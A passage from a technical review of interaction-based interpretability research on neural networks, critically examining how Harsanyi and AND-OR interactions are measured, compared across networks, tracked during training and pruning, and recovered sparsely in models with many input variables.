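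If two networks have the same total interaction strength, a score of 0.25 means about 40% of it coincides, and 0.60 means about 75% does. Ren and colleagues found only a few strong interactions in the five-layer census networks, yet these networks have the lowest similarity scores in the table, so sparse explanations don't have to be similar. Part of the difference may come from the thousands of weak interactions that J includes and Li and Zhang's measure ignores.

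J is also hard to interpret without a chance level. It ignores signs, so effects of +2 and −2 count as perfect agreement. If all the effects in both networks were independent draws from the same bell curve, J would be about 0.41, which is higher than six of the eight scores for normally trained pairs. Unrelated sparse networks would score much lower, because a strong effect in one would usually be paired with a weak effect in the other. A score of 0.25 could therefore be well above chance for the census networks, but the table alone isn't enough to determine whether it is.

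### Why adversarial training may increase agreement

Similarity rose after adversarial training in all eight comparisons. Li and Zhang found a smaller rise for image classifiers trained to recognize the handwritten digit 3. The columns show the threshold for the first network as a share of its largest effect.

| Pair of networks | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, normal | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
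| VGG-13, adversarial | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, normal | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| VGG-16, adversarial | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The advantage of adversarial training is 0.05 or 0.06 at the lowest threshold and mostly disappears at the highest. Adversarial training therefore seems to affect the weaker salient interactions most, while the strongest ones are usually shared even without it.

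Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They altered digit images to fool a VGG-16 network and measured how much the interactions changed relative to their original strength. The relative change was 0.81 for single variables, 2.45 for order three and 14.89 for order six. Some of this increase is expected, because errors in the outputs affect high-order terms most. But if adversarial training makes the outputs steadier, it should remove many of these fragile high-order terms, which are also the ones that two networks are least likely to share. Li and Zhang interpret the greater overlap as a sign that what the networks learned generalizes better. Steadier outputs would produce the same increase, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

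### Language models

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a Llama-based language model, and Phi-4 with a larger Qwen-based one. The Llama-based and Qwen-based models had both been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The prompts were ones for which both models in a pair gave the highest probability to the same next token. An interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

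Requiring an interaction to have the same sign in both models is a better criterion than salience alone, because an interaction that makes a word more likely in one model and less likely in the other is hardly shared knowledge. Sharing was highest for interactions of orders one and two. Zhang and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about orders eight to ten because there were so few interactions of those orders.

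Requiring the same top token makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the prompts on which the models disagree most. The results therefore describe how similar two models' interactions are when their top predictions match. Zhang and colleagues also use agreement with a second network, trained on different images, to judge which interactions generalize.

### What agreement to expect by chance

Li and Zhang drew the random sets in their test from all 2^n possible sets, most of which are of medium order. Salient interactions tend to involve fewer variables. The salient interactions of two networks could therefore overlap far more often than random sets do simply because both networks have mostly low-order interactions.

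Suppose two networks each have 50 salient AND terms: all ten single variables, 25 of the 45 pairs and 15 of the 120 trios, with the pairs and trios chosen at random for each network. On average, the networks will share the ten single variables, about 14 pairs and about two trios. This is an overlap of 52%, even though the networks were matched only on the number of terms of each order. Two random lists of 50 terms drawn from all 1,023 non-empty sets of the ten variables would overlap by only about 5%.

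Overlap would also rise with the threshold. If the first network's ten strongest interactions were eight single variables and two pairs, the second network's list would contain about nine of them on average. Overlap between the invented networks would then be 52% at a low threshold and 91% at a high one, which is close to the pattern Li and Zhang found in real networks.

An order-matched baseline would remove this effect. A researcher would shuffle one network's interaction values among sets of the same order, so that a pair's value could move only to another pair. Repeating the shuffle many times would show how much overlap the orders alone produce. Any overlap beyond that would mean the same pairs and trios matter in both networks. The calculation needs no new runs of the networks, and it would also give the missing chance level for J.

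Even this baseline might be too easy to beat. If both networks respond mainly to a bird's head and wings, interactions among those parts may be large in both networks just because the parts matter individually. A stricter test would check whether the interactions are still similar across the networks after controlling for the importance of each part.

### Extracting interactions from several networks at once

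Chen and colleagues found that the AND-OR fit is unstable, which affects any comparison between networks that relies on it. In their four results, two fits of the same network overlapped by at most 21%.

| Network | Overlap of AND terms | Overlap of OR terms |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

By comparison, BERT-base and BERT-large, fitted separately to another sentence, shared 16 of their 50 strongest interactions, or 32%. This was more overlap than between fits of a single network from different starting values. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different numbers of interactions and the 32% comes from a single sentence. But they suggest that the optimizer's starting values can matter as much as the choice of network.

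They addressed this by fitting the networks together, which raised the number of shared interactions in that sentence from 16 to 25 out of 50. They found that joint fitting produced more sharing than separate fits in three pairs: the two BERT models, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and the image classifiers ResNet-20 and VGG-16. Low-order interactions were again more likely to recur.

The joint fit can correct an error that separate fits make. For example, if two networks both add 1 for each of two words present, their shared function has two equally short explanations, either two single-word terms or an AND term and an OR term. Separate fits could return a different explanation for each network, so the networks would appear to share no interactions although their outputs are identical. The main part of the joint objective is 4 if the explanations differ and 2 if they match, so minimizing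 it favors matching explanations.

But the procedure also favors agreement by giving all the networks a common split between AND and OR effects and limiting how far each can depart from it. The amount of sharing depends, too, on how heavily the procedure penalizes each network's individual effects. When Chen and colleagues raised that penalty, sharing fell while sparsity hardly changed. The networks' outputs still limit how well the explanations can match, but the percentage of shared interactions depends on the procedure as well.

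Chen and colleagues also found more agreement between large language models than between the BERT models. They suggest that smaller networks are less able to discard interactions they have learned incorrectly. The difference could also come from the task, because the BERT models were classifying film reviews while the larger models were predicting the next word of a passage.

### Whether an interaction pushes in a consistent direction

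Recurrence is less meaningful if an interaction supports the correct category on one input and opposes it on the next. For each set S, Li and Zhang count the inputs in a category on which its effect is salient and positive, m⁺, and those on which it is salient and negative, m⁻. They call the following measure *discrimination power*:

β(S) = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻)

An interaction's score is 1 if its sign never changes and 0.5 if the signs are evenly split. For example, an interaction that is positive on 18 motorbikes and negative on two scores 0.9. The overall average weights each interaction by how often it appears, so it equals the share of all salient effects that have the usual sign for their set. This average was usually above 0.8.

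In PointNet, the interaction among the light, front wheel and middle frame was positive on all five motorbikes shown. The interaction among the handle, front wheel and front frame was usually negative.

These scores can't fall below 0.5, so they make the signs of interactions look more consistent than they are. An interaction that appears on one input automatically scores 1, and one that appears on two inputs with random signs scores 0.75 on average. The weighting reduces the influence of these rare interactions but doesn't remove it.

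The test also measures less than the name "discrimination" suggests, because all the inputs come from one category. An interaction that pushes every motorbike towards "motorbike" would score 1, even if it also pushed every airplane towards "motorbike" and so didn't help the network tell them apart.

The function 1 − 0.8^k from the section on counts gets a perfect score on all of these tests. Because its output depends only on how many variables are visible, every input has the same 55 salient AND terms, ten positive single variables and 45 negative pairs. A dictionary of those 55 terms covers every input, two copies of the function agree completely, and no term changes sign. Good results on these tests therefore don't rule out a function that ignores which variables are visible.

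### Networks that should fail

Li and Zhang also checked whether their scores fall when a network has less to learn. They replaced some of the correct labels in a dataset with random ones, then trained a five-layer network on it to predict a phone's location from Wi-Fi signals. As the share of random labels grew, a dictionary of a given size covered fewer of the network's salient interactions, and the direction of the interactions' effects became less consistent. Both scores also fell when they mixed random noise into the training inputs.

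These are the most informative controls in the paper because they keep the architecture and extraction method the same, so the high scores in the other experiments can't come from the procedure alone. Li and Zhang conclude that a network trained on bad labels memorizes individual examples and learns few general patterns. But such a network may also respond less smoothly when variables are removed, which would also lower both scores. The experiment shows that good training data makes interactions recur more, but it doesn't show that each recurring interaction is a separate piece of knowledge.

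Interactions between patches weakened in an experiment with recolored bird photographs, but the experiment did not test whether the same interactions recur. Three image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using the color shortcut, compared with about 96% for networks trained on the original photographs.

Li and Zhang count this as a case where networks don't learn transferable concepts, but here they measured how strong the interactions were, not whether the interactions recur. A blue patch could have the same positive effect in every photograph, which would give the shortcut network excellent dictionary and discrimination scores. Recurrence can therefore show that a network follows a regular rule, but that rule may be wrong.

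### Changing the prompt

If an interaction represents knowledge encoded in a language model about a question, it should persist when the question's formatting changes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The work comes from Tongji University, although its corresponding author, Wen Shen, also co-authored the sparsity proof with Zhang's group.

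Each model received multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks, with each question in five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. The input variables were the words of the question and its answer options. The words of the template, such as "Answer:", stayed visible throughout. The output was the log-odds of the correct answer.

A model correctly answered "dogs" when asked which of four animals does not lay eggs, but changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made it choose a wrong answer. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

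Qin and colleagues found that when the new template changed the model's answer, about 50% of the salient interactions reversed their sign. Another 42.6% to 47.4% kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half in size. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions were unstable, with 60% to 80% unstable in the individual cases they examined.

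Unrelated signs would produce a reversal rate of 50%. The rate covers every interaction that was salient under at least one template, so an interaction that reversed sign was not necessarily equally strong under both. The four-word interaction above counts as a reversal, but it is better described as having disappeared.

Their overall measure, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), has a similar feature. For an interaction with effects a and b under two templates, it calculates

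|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|)/2)

and averages the result over interactions, templates and questions. An unchanged effect scores 0 and a doubling scores 0.67. Any change of sign scores 2, the maximum, even if one of the effects is tiny. Model averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. A score of 1.27 is what an interaction would get if its effect changed by a factor of about 4.5 without changing sign, so even the steadiest model's interactions varied a great deal.

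Some of this instability may come from the extraction. Qin and colleagues fit AND and OR terms together, and Chen and colleagues' results show that such a fit can return very different lists of interactions for the same network and input. Fitting each prompt twice would give a baseline for how much the extracted interactions vary when the prompt stays the same.

But extraction error can't easily explain all of the results, because IPS varies systematically between models. Larger models had lower IPS, and nearly all models trained to follow instructions had lower IPS than their base versions. Worked examples in the prompt also lowered it, and the first example usually accounted for most of the drop. Models that send each token through only some of their subnetworks had higher IPS than models that use all their weights, even when the number of active weights was similar. Models with lower IPS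 also tended to give the same answer across templates more often. These patterns held on open-ended tasks and when Qin and colleagues paraphrased or reordered the instructions.

Low-order interactions were the most stable, and the factors that reduced IPS mainly stabilized these further, while high-order interactions remained highly sensitive. Low-order interactions were also the most likely to recur in the comparisons between networks. Noise in the outputs would produce the same pattern.

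Qin and colleagues take their findings as evidence that a model's internal patterns are unreliable. The definition of an interaction also allows a simpler description, in which the template's format is itself an input variable, "present" in the original version and "masked" in the altered one. For plain AND terms, the change in I(S) between the two templates then equals the interaction between S and the format. The shift from 0.52 to −0.06 would become an interaction of 0.58 among five variables, four words and the capitalization of "Answers". An explanation extracted under a single template leaves out every interaction with the format, so it can look sparser and lower in order than one that includes the format.

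## Which orders of interaction networks learn, and which generalise

In the comparisons above, low-order interactions were the most likely to recur across networks and the most stable when a prompt's format changed. Zhang's group links this to overfitting. They argue that a network first learns simple interactions that also work on new data, then adds complex ones that mostly fit its training examples. They have tested this by tracking interactions during training, comparing networks trained on different data, and deleting weights from trained networks.

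### Two phases of training

Researchers track how interactions develop by extracting them from copies of a network saved during training, then adding up the absolute effects of the salient interactions at each order. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* reports two phases in several image classifiers, two BERT models and a network that recognizes 3D objects. In the first phase, the medium-order interactions that dominate an untrained network shrink towards zero, along with the high-order ones, while low-order interactions grow. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of higher and higher order.

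Zhang and colleagues repeated this in 2026 with a VGG-16 image classifier. They trained it for 256 epochs (passes through the training data) on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, and extracted interactions from one validation image per category. After eight epochs, most of the interaction strength was at orders one and two. The strength at medium and high orders then grew steadily as the network overfitted.

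*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, which first described the pattern, reports that the second phase begins at about the time the gap between test and training loss starts to widen. Loss measures how wrong a network's predictions are. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, divide the process into three phases. In the first, the network removes noisy interactions and adds simple ones. In the other two, it adds increasingly complex ones that generalize less well. They conclude that interactions that don't generalize are the direct cause of the gap between the losses.

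That conclusion is partly true by definition. A network's output is exactly the sum of its interactions, so any error in the output must also appear in the interactions. The informative finding is that the change appears mostly at medium and high orders.

These studies measure each order's strength relative to the other orders, because a network's outputs grow a lot during training. An order's share can therefore fall while its strength rises. For example, if low orders supply 9 of 10 units of strength early on and 15 of 30 later, their share drops from 90% to 50%. So the second phase doesn't necessarily mean that a network loses the simple interactions it learned first.

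The 2026 measurements also used images that the network had not trained on, so the high-order interactions can't be the result of memorising those images. The network may have become more sensitive to missing patches, which would strengthen high-order terms on any image.

### A theory based on shrinking noise

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* also contains a mathematical account of the two phases. It treats training on one input as a regression problem and starts from universal matching:

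v(S) = Σ_T w_T · J_T(S)

where J_T(S) is the AND gate over T and w_T is the current strength of the interaction. The target of the regression is the output y_S of the same network at the end of training, and the interactions in that final network, w*_T, serve as the "true" ones.

An ordinary regression would reach these true interactions at once, so the theory adds noise to slow it down. Each J_T gets its own independent error with variance 2^{|T|}σ². A large σ² represents a network early in training, when its weights are still mostly random, and σ² shrinks as training continues. Averaged over this noise, the quantity to minimize is

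average over S of (y_S − Σ_T w_T · J_T(S))² + σ² · Σ_T 2^{|T|} · w_T²

The second part penalizes strong interactions, and the penalty doubles with each order. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and it has an exact solution:

ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿD)⁻¹ JᵀJ w*

Here J is the table of zeros and ones showing which AND gates fire on which masked samples, and D is the diagonal matrix of noise variances.

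A regression with only one AND gate shows what the solution does. A gate over k variables fires on one masked sample in 2^k, so higher-order gates have less data to support them as well as a larger penalty. The learned strength is w*/(1 + 4^k σ²), which gives these shares of the final strength:

| Noise σ² | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 4 | Order 6 | Order 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 86% | 28% | 2% | 0.2% |
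| 0.0001 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 71% | 13% |

With strong noise, the network learns only interactions of the lowest orders. As the noise falls, it learns higher orders one after another, as in the second phase. For the full regression, the paper proves that the factor controlling an interaction's strength depends only on the interaction's order, the number of variables and the noise level σ². In numerical calculations for several numbers of variables, low orders lose their advantage as σ² decreases. At σ² = 0, the solution equals the final interactions.

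The paper treats the first phase in much less mathematical detail. It interprets this phase as the removal of the network's random initial interactions as the network moves towards the solution for large σ².

The result depends heavily on how the noise enters the regression. Random errors in the outputs add noise to each interaction, and the amount depends on the interaction's order but not on its strength. This noise would add a constant to the loss and leave the best weights unchanged. The penalty appears only because the paper makes the noise in each term proportional to w_T, a step it presents as a simplification. The theory therefore shows that noise of this form would delay the learning of high-order interactions, but not that networks have such noise.

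The comparison with real networks is also a weaker test than it looks, because the researchers chose the value of σ² that best matched the measured strengths at each epoch and took the true interactions from the end of the same training run. Still, reproducing a whole distribution over orders with one number per epoch is notable. A stronger test would estimate the noise independently, for example by slightly disturbing the network's weights at each epoch, and then predict the distribution.

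The equations don't involve new data and therefore don't establish whether high-order interactions generalize. The penalty applies to useful and useless patterns alike, so a complex pattern that held for every future input would appear just as late in training as an accidental one. According to the paper, the final interactions include overfitted ones.

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* cites a related 2023 result from the group on Bayesian networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. That work found that Bayesian networks in which each weight varies independently have more difficulty with high-order interactions than ordinary networks do. This fits the noise theory, because the weights of such a network keep varying.

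### A test with two halves of the data

To test generalisation, Zhang and colleagues split the Tiny-ImageNet training set in half. They trained one VGG-16 network, the *target model*, on the first half and another, the *baseline model*, on the second. An interaction in the target model counts as generalisable if the same set of variables has a salient interaction with the same sign in the baseline model. The score for each order is the share of the target model's interaction strength at that order that comes from generalisable interactions.

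More than 70% of the interaction strength at order one was generalizable, but only 32.75% was at order six. Positive effects, which support the correct category, were more generalizable (42.7%) than negative ones (31.6%). The low-order interactions present after eight epochs already generalized well.

The two networks had the same design and learned the same categories from the same kind of photographs, yet more than half of the target model's positive effect and more than two-thirds of its negative effect had no match in the baseline model. Each network was trained on only half the data, so one trained on the whole collection might do better.

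The difference between positive and negative effects is unsurprising, because training pushes both networks to raise the log-odds of the correct category but nothing pushes them to make the same mistakes. If negative effects also tend to be of higher order, some of the difference could come from order rather than sign.

### What agreement between the networks can show

Training the two models on separate halves of the data gives this test an advantage over comparisons between networks trained on the same data. If the target model memorized an odd detail of one photograph, the baseline model is unlikely to have learned it, because it was not trained on that photograph. Agreement between the models is therefore reasonable evidence that an interaction reflects something common to both halves.

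A pattern common to both halves can still be a shortcut, like the colors in the altered bird photographs. If most photographs of one animal have snow in the background, an interaction that relies on snow would pass the test but fail on a picture of the animal indoors. The two networks also have the same architecture, so masking patches may affect them in similar ways. That shared effect would count as generalizable even if it had nothing to do with the photographs.

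Disagreement is harder to interpret. The target model might have learned a useful pattern from examples that are rare in the other half. Noise can also make networks that share an interaction appear to disagree, especially at high orders. For example, suppose two networks have the same true interaction of size 1, and each of their outputs contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At order one, the noise in the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the signs nearly always agree. At order six the standard deviation is 0.8 and the signs agree about 81% of the time. At order ten it is 3.2 and they agree only 53% of the time.

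Chance agreement also depends on order, as in the earlier comparisons between networks. If nine of the ten single-variable AND terms are salient and positive in each network, about 90% of those salient terms will match by chance. If 20 of the 210 possible AND terms of order six are salient in each network, with random signs, fewer than 5% of the salient terms will match by chance. The 32.75% at order six might therefore be further above chance than the 70% at order one, but checking this would require a chance baseline for each order.

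A more direct test of generalization would be to remove the unshared interactions from the sum for each new image and check whether the remaining terms predict the correct category better than the full output does. If so, the unshared interactions would be hurting accuracy; otherwise, the networks might have learned different useful patterns.

### A different meaning of order

One well-known result appears to contradict the two-phase pattern. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extends a 2022 conference paper on how networks learn interactions between pairs of variables. They find that networks learn low-order and high-order interactions well, but that middle-order interactions are much weaker. The pattern appears in image, text, point-cloud and tabular networks. It is present by epoch 10 and persists until the end of training. Zhang is a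 corresponding author, so the two results come from overlapping groups.

The word "order" has a different meaning in this work. Deng and colleagues take a pair of variables, i and j, and a set S of other visible variables, which they call the context. They measure

Δv(i,j,S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S)

and average it over all contexts with exactly m variables. The result, I^(m)(i,j), is the interaction of order m. So m is the number of other variables visible while the researcher measures the pair, and it runs from 0 to n − 2.

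*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* describes Harsanyi interactions as the components of this measure. By universal matching, Δv(i,j,S) is the sum of all Harsanyi interactions that contain i and j and otherwise only variables from S. A random context of m variables contains a particular set L with probability C(m,|L|)/C(n−2,|L|), so

I^(m)(i,j) = Σ_L [C(m,|L|)/C(n−2,|L|)] · I({i,j}∪L)

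where L runs over all sets of up to m other variables. With no context, only the pair's own Harsanyi interaction remains. With every other variable visible, the measure is the sum of all Harsanyi interactions that contain both i and j, from order two to order n. "High order" in this sense therefore includes all the low-order Harsanyi terms at full weight.

The table shows the measure for variables 1 and 2 out of ten, in some made-up cases. The last row gives typical absolute sizes.

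| Function | Harsanyi orders | m = 0 | m = 4 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate over variables 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND gate over variables 1 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AND gate over variables 1 to 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| +1 for every pair, −0.25 for every trio | 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Independent random outputs with a spread of 1 | all | 2 | 0.24 | 2 |

A pair interaction counts equally at every value of m. With ten variables, the six-variable gate is a medium-order Harsanyi interaction, but it contributes almost nothing at m = 4 and its full weight at m = 8. The two findings are therefore compatible, because a network can gain medium-order Harsanyi interactions during overfitting and still have weak middle orders by the other measure.

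In the fourth row, the strength is 1 with no context, 0 in the middle and 1 again with full context. This is the U-shape that Deng and colleagues describe, and it occurs in a function with no Harsanyi interaction above order three. The function's output rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as more variables become visible. Averaged over all pairs, the measure exactly equals v̄(m+2) − 2v̄(m+1) + v̄(m), where v̄(k) is the average k-order output. The smoothness criterion of Zhang and colleagues limits the same quantity. An S-shaped rise in the average output makes this quantity positive at the start, close to zero in the middle and negative at the end.

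### Why middle orders are weak

Random outputs also give a U-shape, because the measure averages the interaction over all contexts of a given size. With ten variables, a pair has one context of size zero and one of size eight, but 70 of size four. If the interaction varies randomly between contexts, averaging 70 values cancels most of the variation.

The theoretical explanation from Deng and colleagues works in much the same way. They split each update of the network's weights into parts that belong to interactions of different orders. They then assume that the gradient of Δv(i,j,S), which shows how changing the weights would change it, averages to zero over pairs and contexts. It follows that the learning strength of order m is proportional to

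(n − m − 1) / √C(n−2, m)

The square root comes from averaging many gradients that point in unrelated directions. With n = 10, the learning strength at m = 4 is 7% of its value at m = 0, and at m = 8 it is 11%. The curve is a very lopsided U, with high orders hardly stronger than middle ones. To match real networks, the paper replaces n with a much smaller number, which raises the right-hand side of the curve, on the grounds that networks have redundant features and so effectively use fewer dimensions.

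The theory may be correct about the gradients, but a weak average at middle orders doesn't mean that pairs interact weakly in medium-sized contexts. A pair could interact strongly in all 70 contexts, positively in half and negatively in the other half, and the average could still be zero. Taking the absolute value in each context before averaging would distinguish this case from a true absence of interaction.

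### Training networks to favor some orders

Deng and colleagues also changed which orders networks rely on and measured the effects, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between order and overfitting. They compared a network's outputs on smaller and larger sets of visible variables to get a signal that depends mainly on a chosen range of context sizes. One loss term trains the network to classify correctly from this signal alone. Another makes predictions from the signal as uncertain as possible, which suppresses the orders in that range.

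In the "low-order" networks, interactions with contexts of at least 70% of the variables were suppressed, while in the "high-order" networks, those with contexts of up to half the variables were suppressed. The table shows the results for VGG-16. The gap is the test loss minus the training loss, and the test losses are the sums of the other two columns.

| Dataset | Network | Training loss | Gap | Test loss |
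|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Low-order | 0.059 | 0.396 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 0.002 | 0.507 | 0.509 |
| CIFAR-10 | High-order | 0.002 | 0.614 | 0.616 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Low-order | 0.226 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Normal | 0.006 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | High-order | 0.011 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The low-order networks fit their training data less closely but had the smallest gaps and the lowest test losses. On tabular data, however, all the variants had similar final test accuracy. A network can have a lower loss at the same accuracy if it is less confident in its mistakes, so low orders may improve calibration more than accuracy.

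Low-order networks also resisted adversarial attacks better. On the census data, a five-layer low-order network classified 42.4% of altered inputs correctly, compared with 38.2% for the normal network and 7.3% for the high-order one. High-order networks were better at using the overall layout of an image. They did much better when masking removed only the edges of an image than when it removed random parts, whereas low-order networks did about equally well either way.

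These experiments controlled the size of the context, so they don't prove that low-order Harsanyi interactions generalize better. In a network with only pairwise Harsanyi interactions, each pair interacts with the same strength at every context size, so the network would not count as low-order here. For a pair to interact strongly when few other variables are visible and not at all when all of them are, the network needs higher-order Harsanyi terms that cancel the pair's effect. A similar experiment could penalize Harsanyi interactions by order and compare test accuracy.

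### What pruning removes

Pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights to make it smaller, is another way to see which interactions matter. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, the researchers pruned increasing shares of the weights in a ResNet-56 and a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining the networks afterwards. They counted an interaction as preserved if it stayed salient and kept its sign, and they treated orders one to three as low and all others as high.

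| | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights pruned, ResNet-56 | up to 14.6% | up to 39.7% | up to 50.2% |
| Weights pruned, VGG-19 | up to 59.8% | up to 77.4% | up to 99.2% |
| Accuracy | about 92.1% | falls to about 10.3% | about 10.0% |
| Low-order strength preserved | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| High-order strength preserved | 30% | 1% | 1% |

In the first phase of pruning, both networks lost about 70% of their high-order interaction strength with almost no effect on accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when the low-order interactions disappeared, falling to the level of random guessing among ten categories. The two networks tolerated very different amounts of pruning, so the percentage of weights removed poorly predicts the damage.

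The positive and negative effects of the high-order interactions removed in the first phase also nearly cancelled, leaving a net effect of only about 4% of their total size. The paper describes these interactions as noise-like patterns. The cancellation is related to the stable accuracy. When pruning leaves the output on a complete image unchanged, the net effect of the removed interactions must equal the combined net effect of any new interactions and any changes in the preserved ones. Large removed effects that all had the same sign would usually have changed the output. With random signs alone, 100 interactions of equal size would have a net effect of about 8% of their total size.

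The researchers then pruned larger image classifiers and language models by either skipping one block of layers or randomly deleting 3% to 15% of the network's internal dimensions. When the test loss rose only a little, about 70% of the strength of low-order interactions and 15% of the strength of high-order ones remained. When it rose a lot, the figures were about 40% and 10%. High-order interactions mostly disappeared in both cases, so only the loss of low-order ones distinguished harmful pruning from harmless pruning.

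The paper concludes that losing low-order interactions directly causes the drop in performance. But the interactions are calculated from the same outputs that determine performance, so their loss describes the failure more than it causes it. The paper also lists as a limitation that it has no proof that low-order interactions survive pruning better. They may do so because small errors in the outputs disturb high-order interactions most. The researchers could test this by adding random errors to the original network's outputs, equal in size to the errors pruning causes. If just as many high-order interactions disappeared, their loss would reveal little about pruning itself.

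The study also compares the pruned networks with reference networks to see whether the lost interactions were generalizable. Harmful pruning removed about 35% of the generalizable strength, and harmless pruning about 10%. ResNet-56 and VGG-19 act as references for each other, but both were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, so an accidental pattern that both learned from those images would count as generalizable. The joint fit used in the comparison also favors shared interactions. For both reasons, this is weaker evidence about generalization to new data than the test with two halves of Tiny-ImageNet.

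In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and penalized interactions that the two did not share. VGG-16 and AlexNet classifiers trained this way kept their accuracy at higher pruning ratios than ordinary ones did. The penalty also pushes the two networks towards similar outputs on masked images, which might by itself protect them from pruning. Training another pair to match each other's outputs without calculating any interactions would show how much the interactions contribute.

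## Sparse recovery on inputs with hundreds of variables

The counts of salient interactions come from inputs with about a dozen variables, because each added variable doubles the number of masked samples. At 100 model runs per second, one input with 20 variables takes about three hours, and one with 30 takes about four months. A 300-word film review would need about 10^90 runs, so nobody can check directly whether the interactions among its words are sparse.

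If the interactions are sparse, though, finding them may take far fewer runs. 100 sets and 100 weights fully describe a function with 100 nonzero interactions, and a single run gives information about many of those interactions. Since 2024, a group at UC Berkeley has published three methods that use this idea. Their experiments also provide evidence about sparsity from outside Zhang's group.

### Hiding words in groups

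The first method is the sparse Möbius transform, which Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, designed to recover Harsanyi interactions directly. It hides words in groups instead of one at a time. Suppose a six-word input has only three interactions, I({1}) = 2, I({3,5}) = 3 and I({2,4}) = −1. The researcher puts words 1 and 2 in group A and words 3 and 4 in group B, and leaves words 5 and 6 visible. Four runs cover every way of hiding the two groups:

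| Hidden | Output |
|---|---|
| neither group | 4 |
| group A | 3 |
| group B | 2 |
| both groups | 0 |

If we treat each group as a single variable, the usual formula gives 2 for A, 3 for B and 4 − 2 − 3 + 0 = −1 for the pair. Each result is the sum of all interactions that touch exactly those groups. Here each sum contains only one interaction, so the three weights are already correct.

The researcher still has to find out which words each weight belongs to. Repeating the four runs with word 5 also hidden changes the result for B from 3 to 0, so that interaction includes word 5. With word 6 hidden instead, the result stays at 3, so word 6 isn't involved. If two interactions were in the same sum, hiding a word that belongs to only one of them would remove only part of the total, which would reveal the collision. The program then tries other groupings in which the two may separate. Once it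 identifies one, it subtracts that interaction from every sum that contains it, which can expose the other.

Testing hundreds of words one at a time is slow, so Kang and colleagues use *group testing*. The technique dates from a proposal to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples. A pooled sample tests positive if at least one soldier in the pool is infected. Similarly, hiding a pool of words switches off an AND interaction if the pool contains at least one of the interaction's words. With well-chosen pools, about t log n tests are enough to find an interaction's t words among n words.

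For K interactions of order at most t, the whole procedure takes on the order of Kt log n model runs. With K = 100, t = 5 and n = 1,000 words, that is about 5,000 runs before constant factors. There are more than eight trillion possible sets of up to five words, so even listing the candidates would be impractical.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem behind this result assumes that the K interactions are spread at random over all sets of up to t variables. Almost all such sets have the maximum size (about 99.5% of them with 1,000 variables and t = 5), whereas the interactions in trained networks are mostly of low order. Real interactions also tend to share words. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that two words that interact strongly as a pair are likely to appear together in strong three-word interactions. They assumed random placement to study how hard the problem is in general, and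 suggest that a method adapted to real functions could exploit the overlap.

A second assumption is that every other interaction is zero. A version of the theorem allows for noise, but assumes the same amount in every group-level sum. If the noise is in the model's outputs, the noise in each sum grows with the number of groups involved, just as it grows with the order of an ordinary Harsanyi interaction. The theorem doesn't cover this growth, and the Berkeley researchers report in their next paper that it causes the method to fail in practice.

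The 2024 paper also presents evidence that the functions computed by real models are sparse and of low order. The evidence comes from three models: a breast-cancer classifier with 20 measurements as variables, a BERT sentiment classifier on reviews of 17 to 19 words, and a BERT model answering multiple-choice questions about passages of 15 sentences. The cancer classifier is a set of decision trees, not a neural network. In each case, a few thousand AND terms brought R² close to 1.

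Kang and colleagues chose these terms by order, not by the size of their Harsanyi interactions. They started with the lowest-order sets, added higher-order sets until they had the desired number, and fitted all the weights by least squares. An 18-word review has 4,048 sets of up to four words, including the empty set, so "a few thousand" terms could mean nearly everything up to order four. The experiment therefore shows that a low-order formula can approximate the outputs, but not that a few particular combinations matter. The function 1 − 0.8^k from the section on counts does very well on such a test, although it treats all its variables alike.

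### The Fourier expansion

To avoid the growth of noise, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, switched from AND terms to the Fourier expansion:

v(S) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^{|S∩T|}

Each Fourier coefficient F(T) multiplies a parity function, which is +1 when an even number of the variables in T are visible and −1 when an odd number are. F(T) is the average of the model's output times this sign over all 2^n masked samples.

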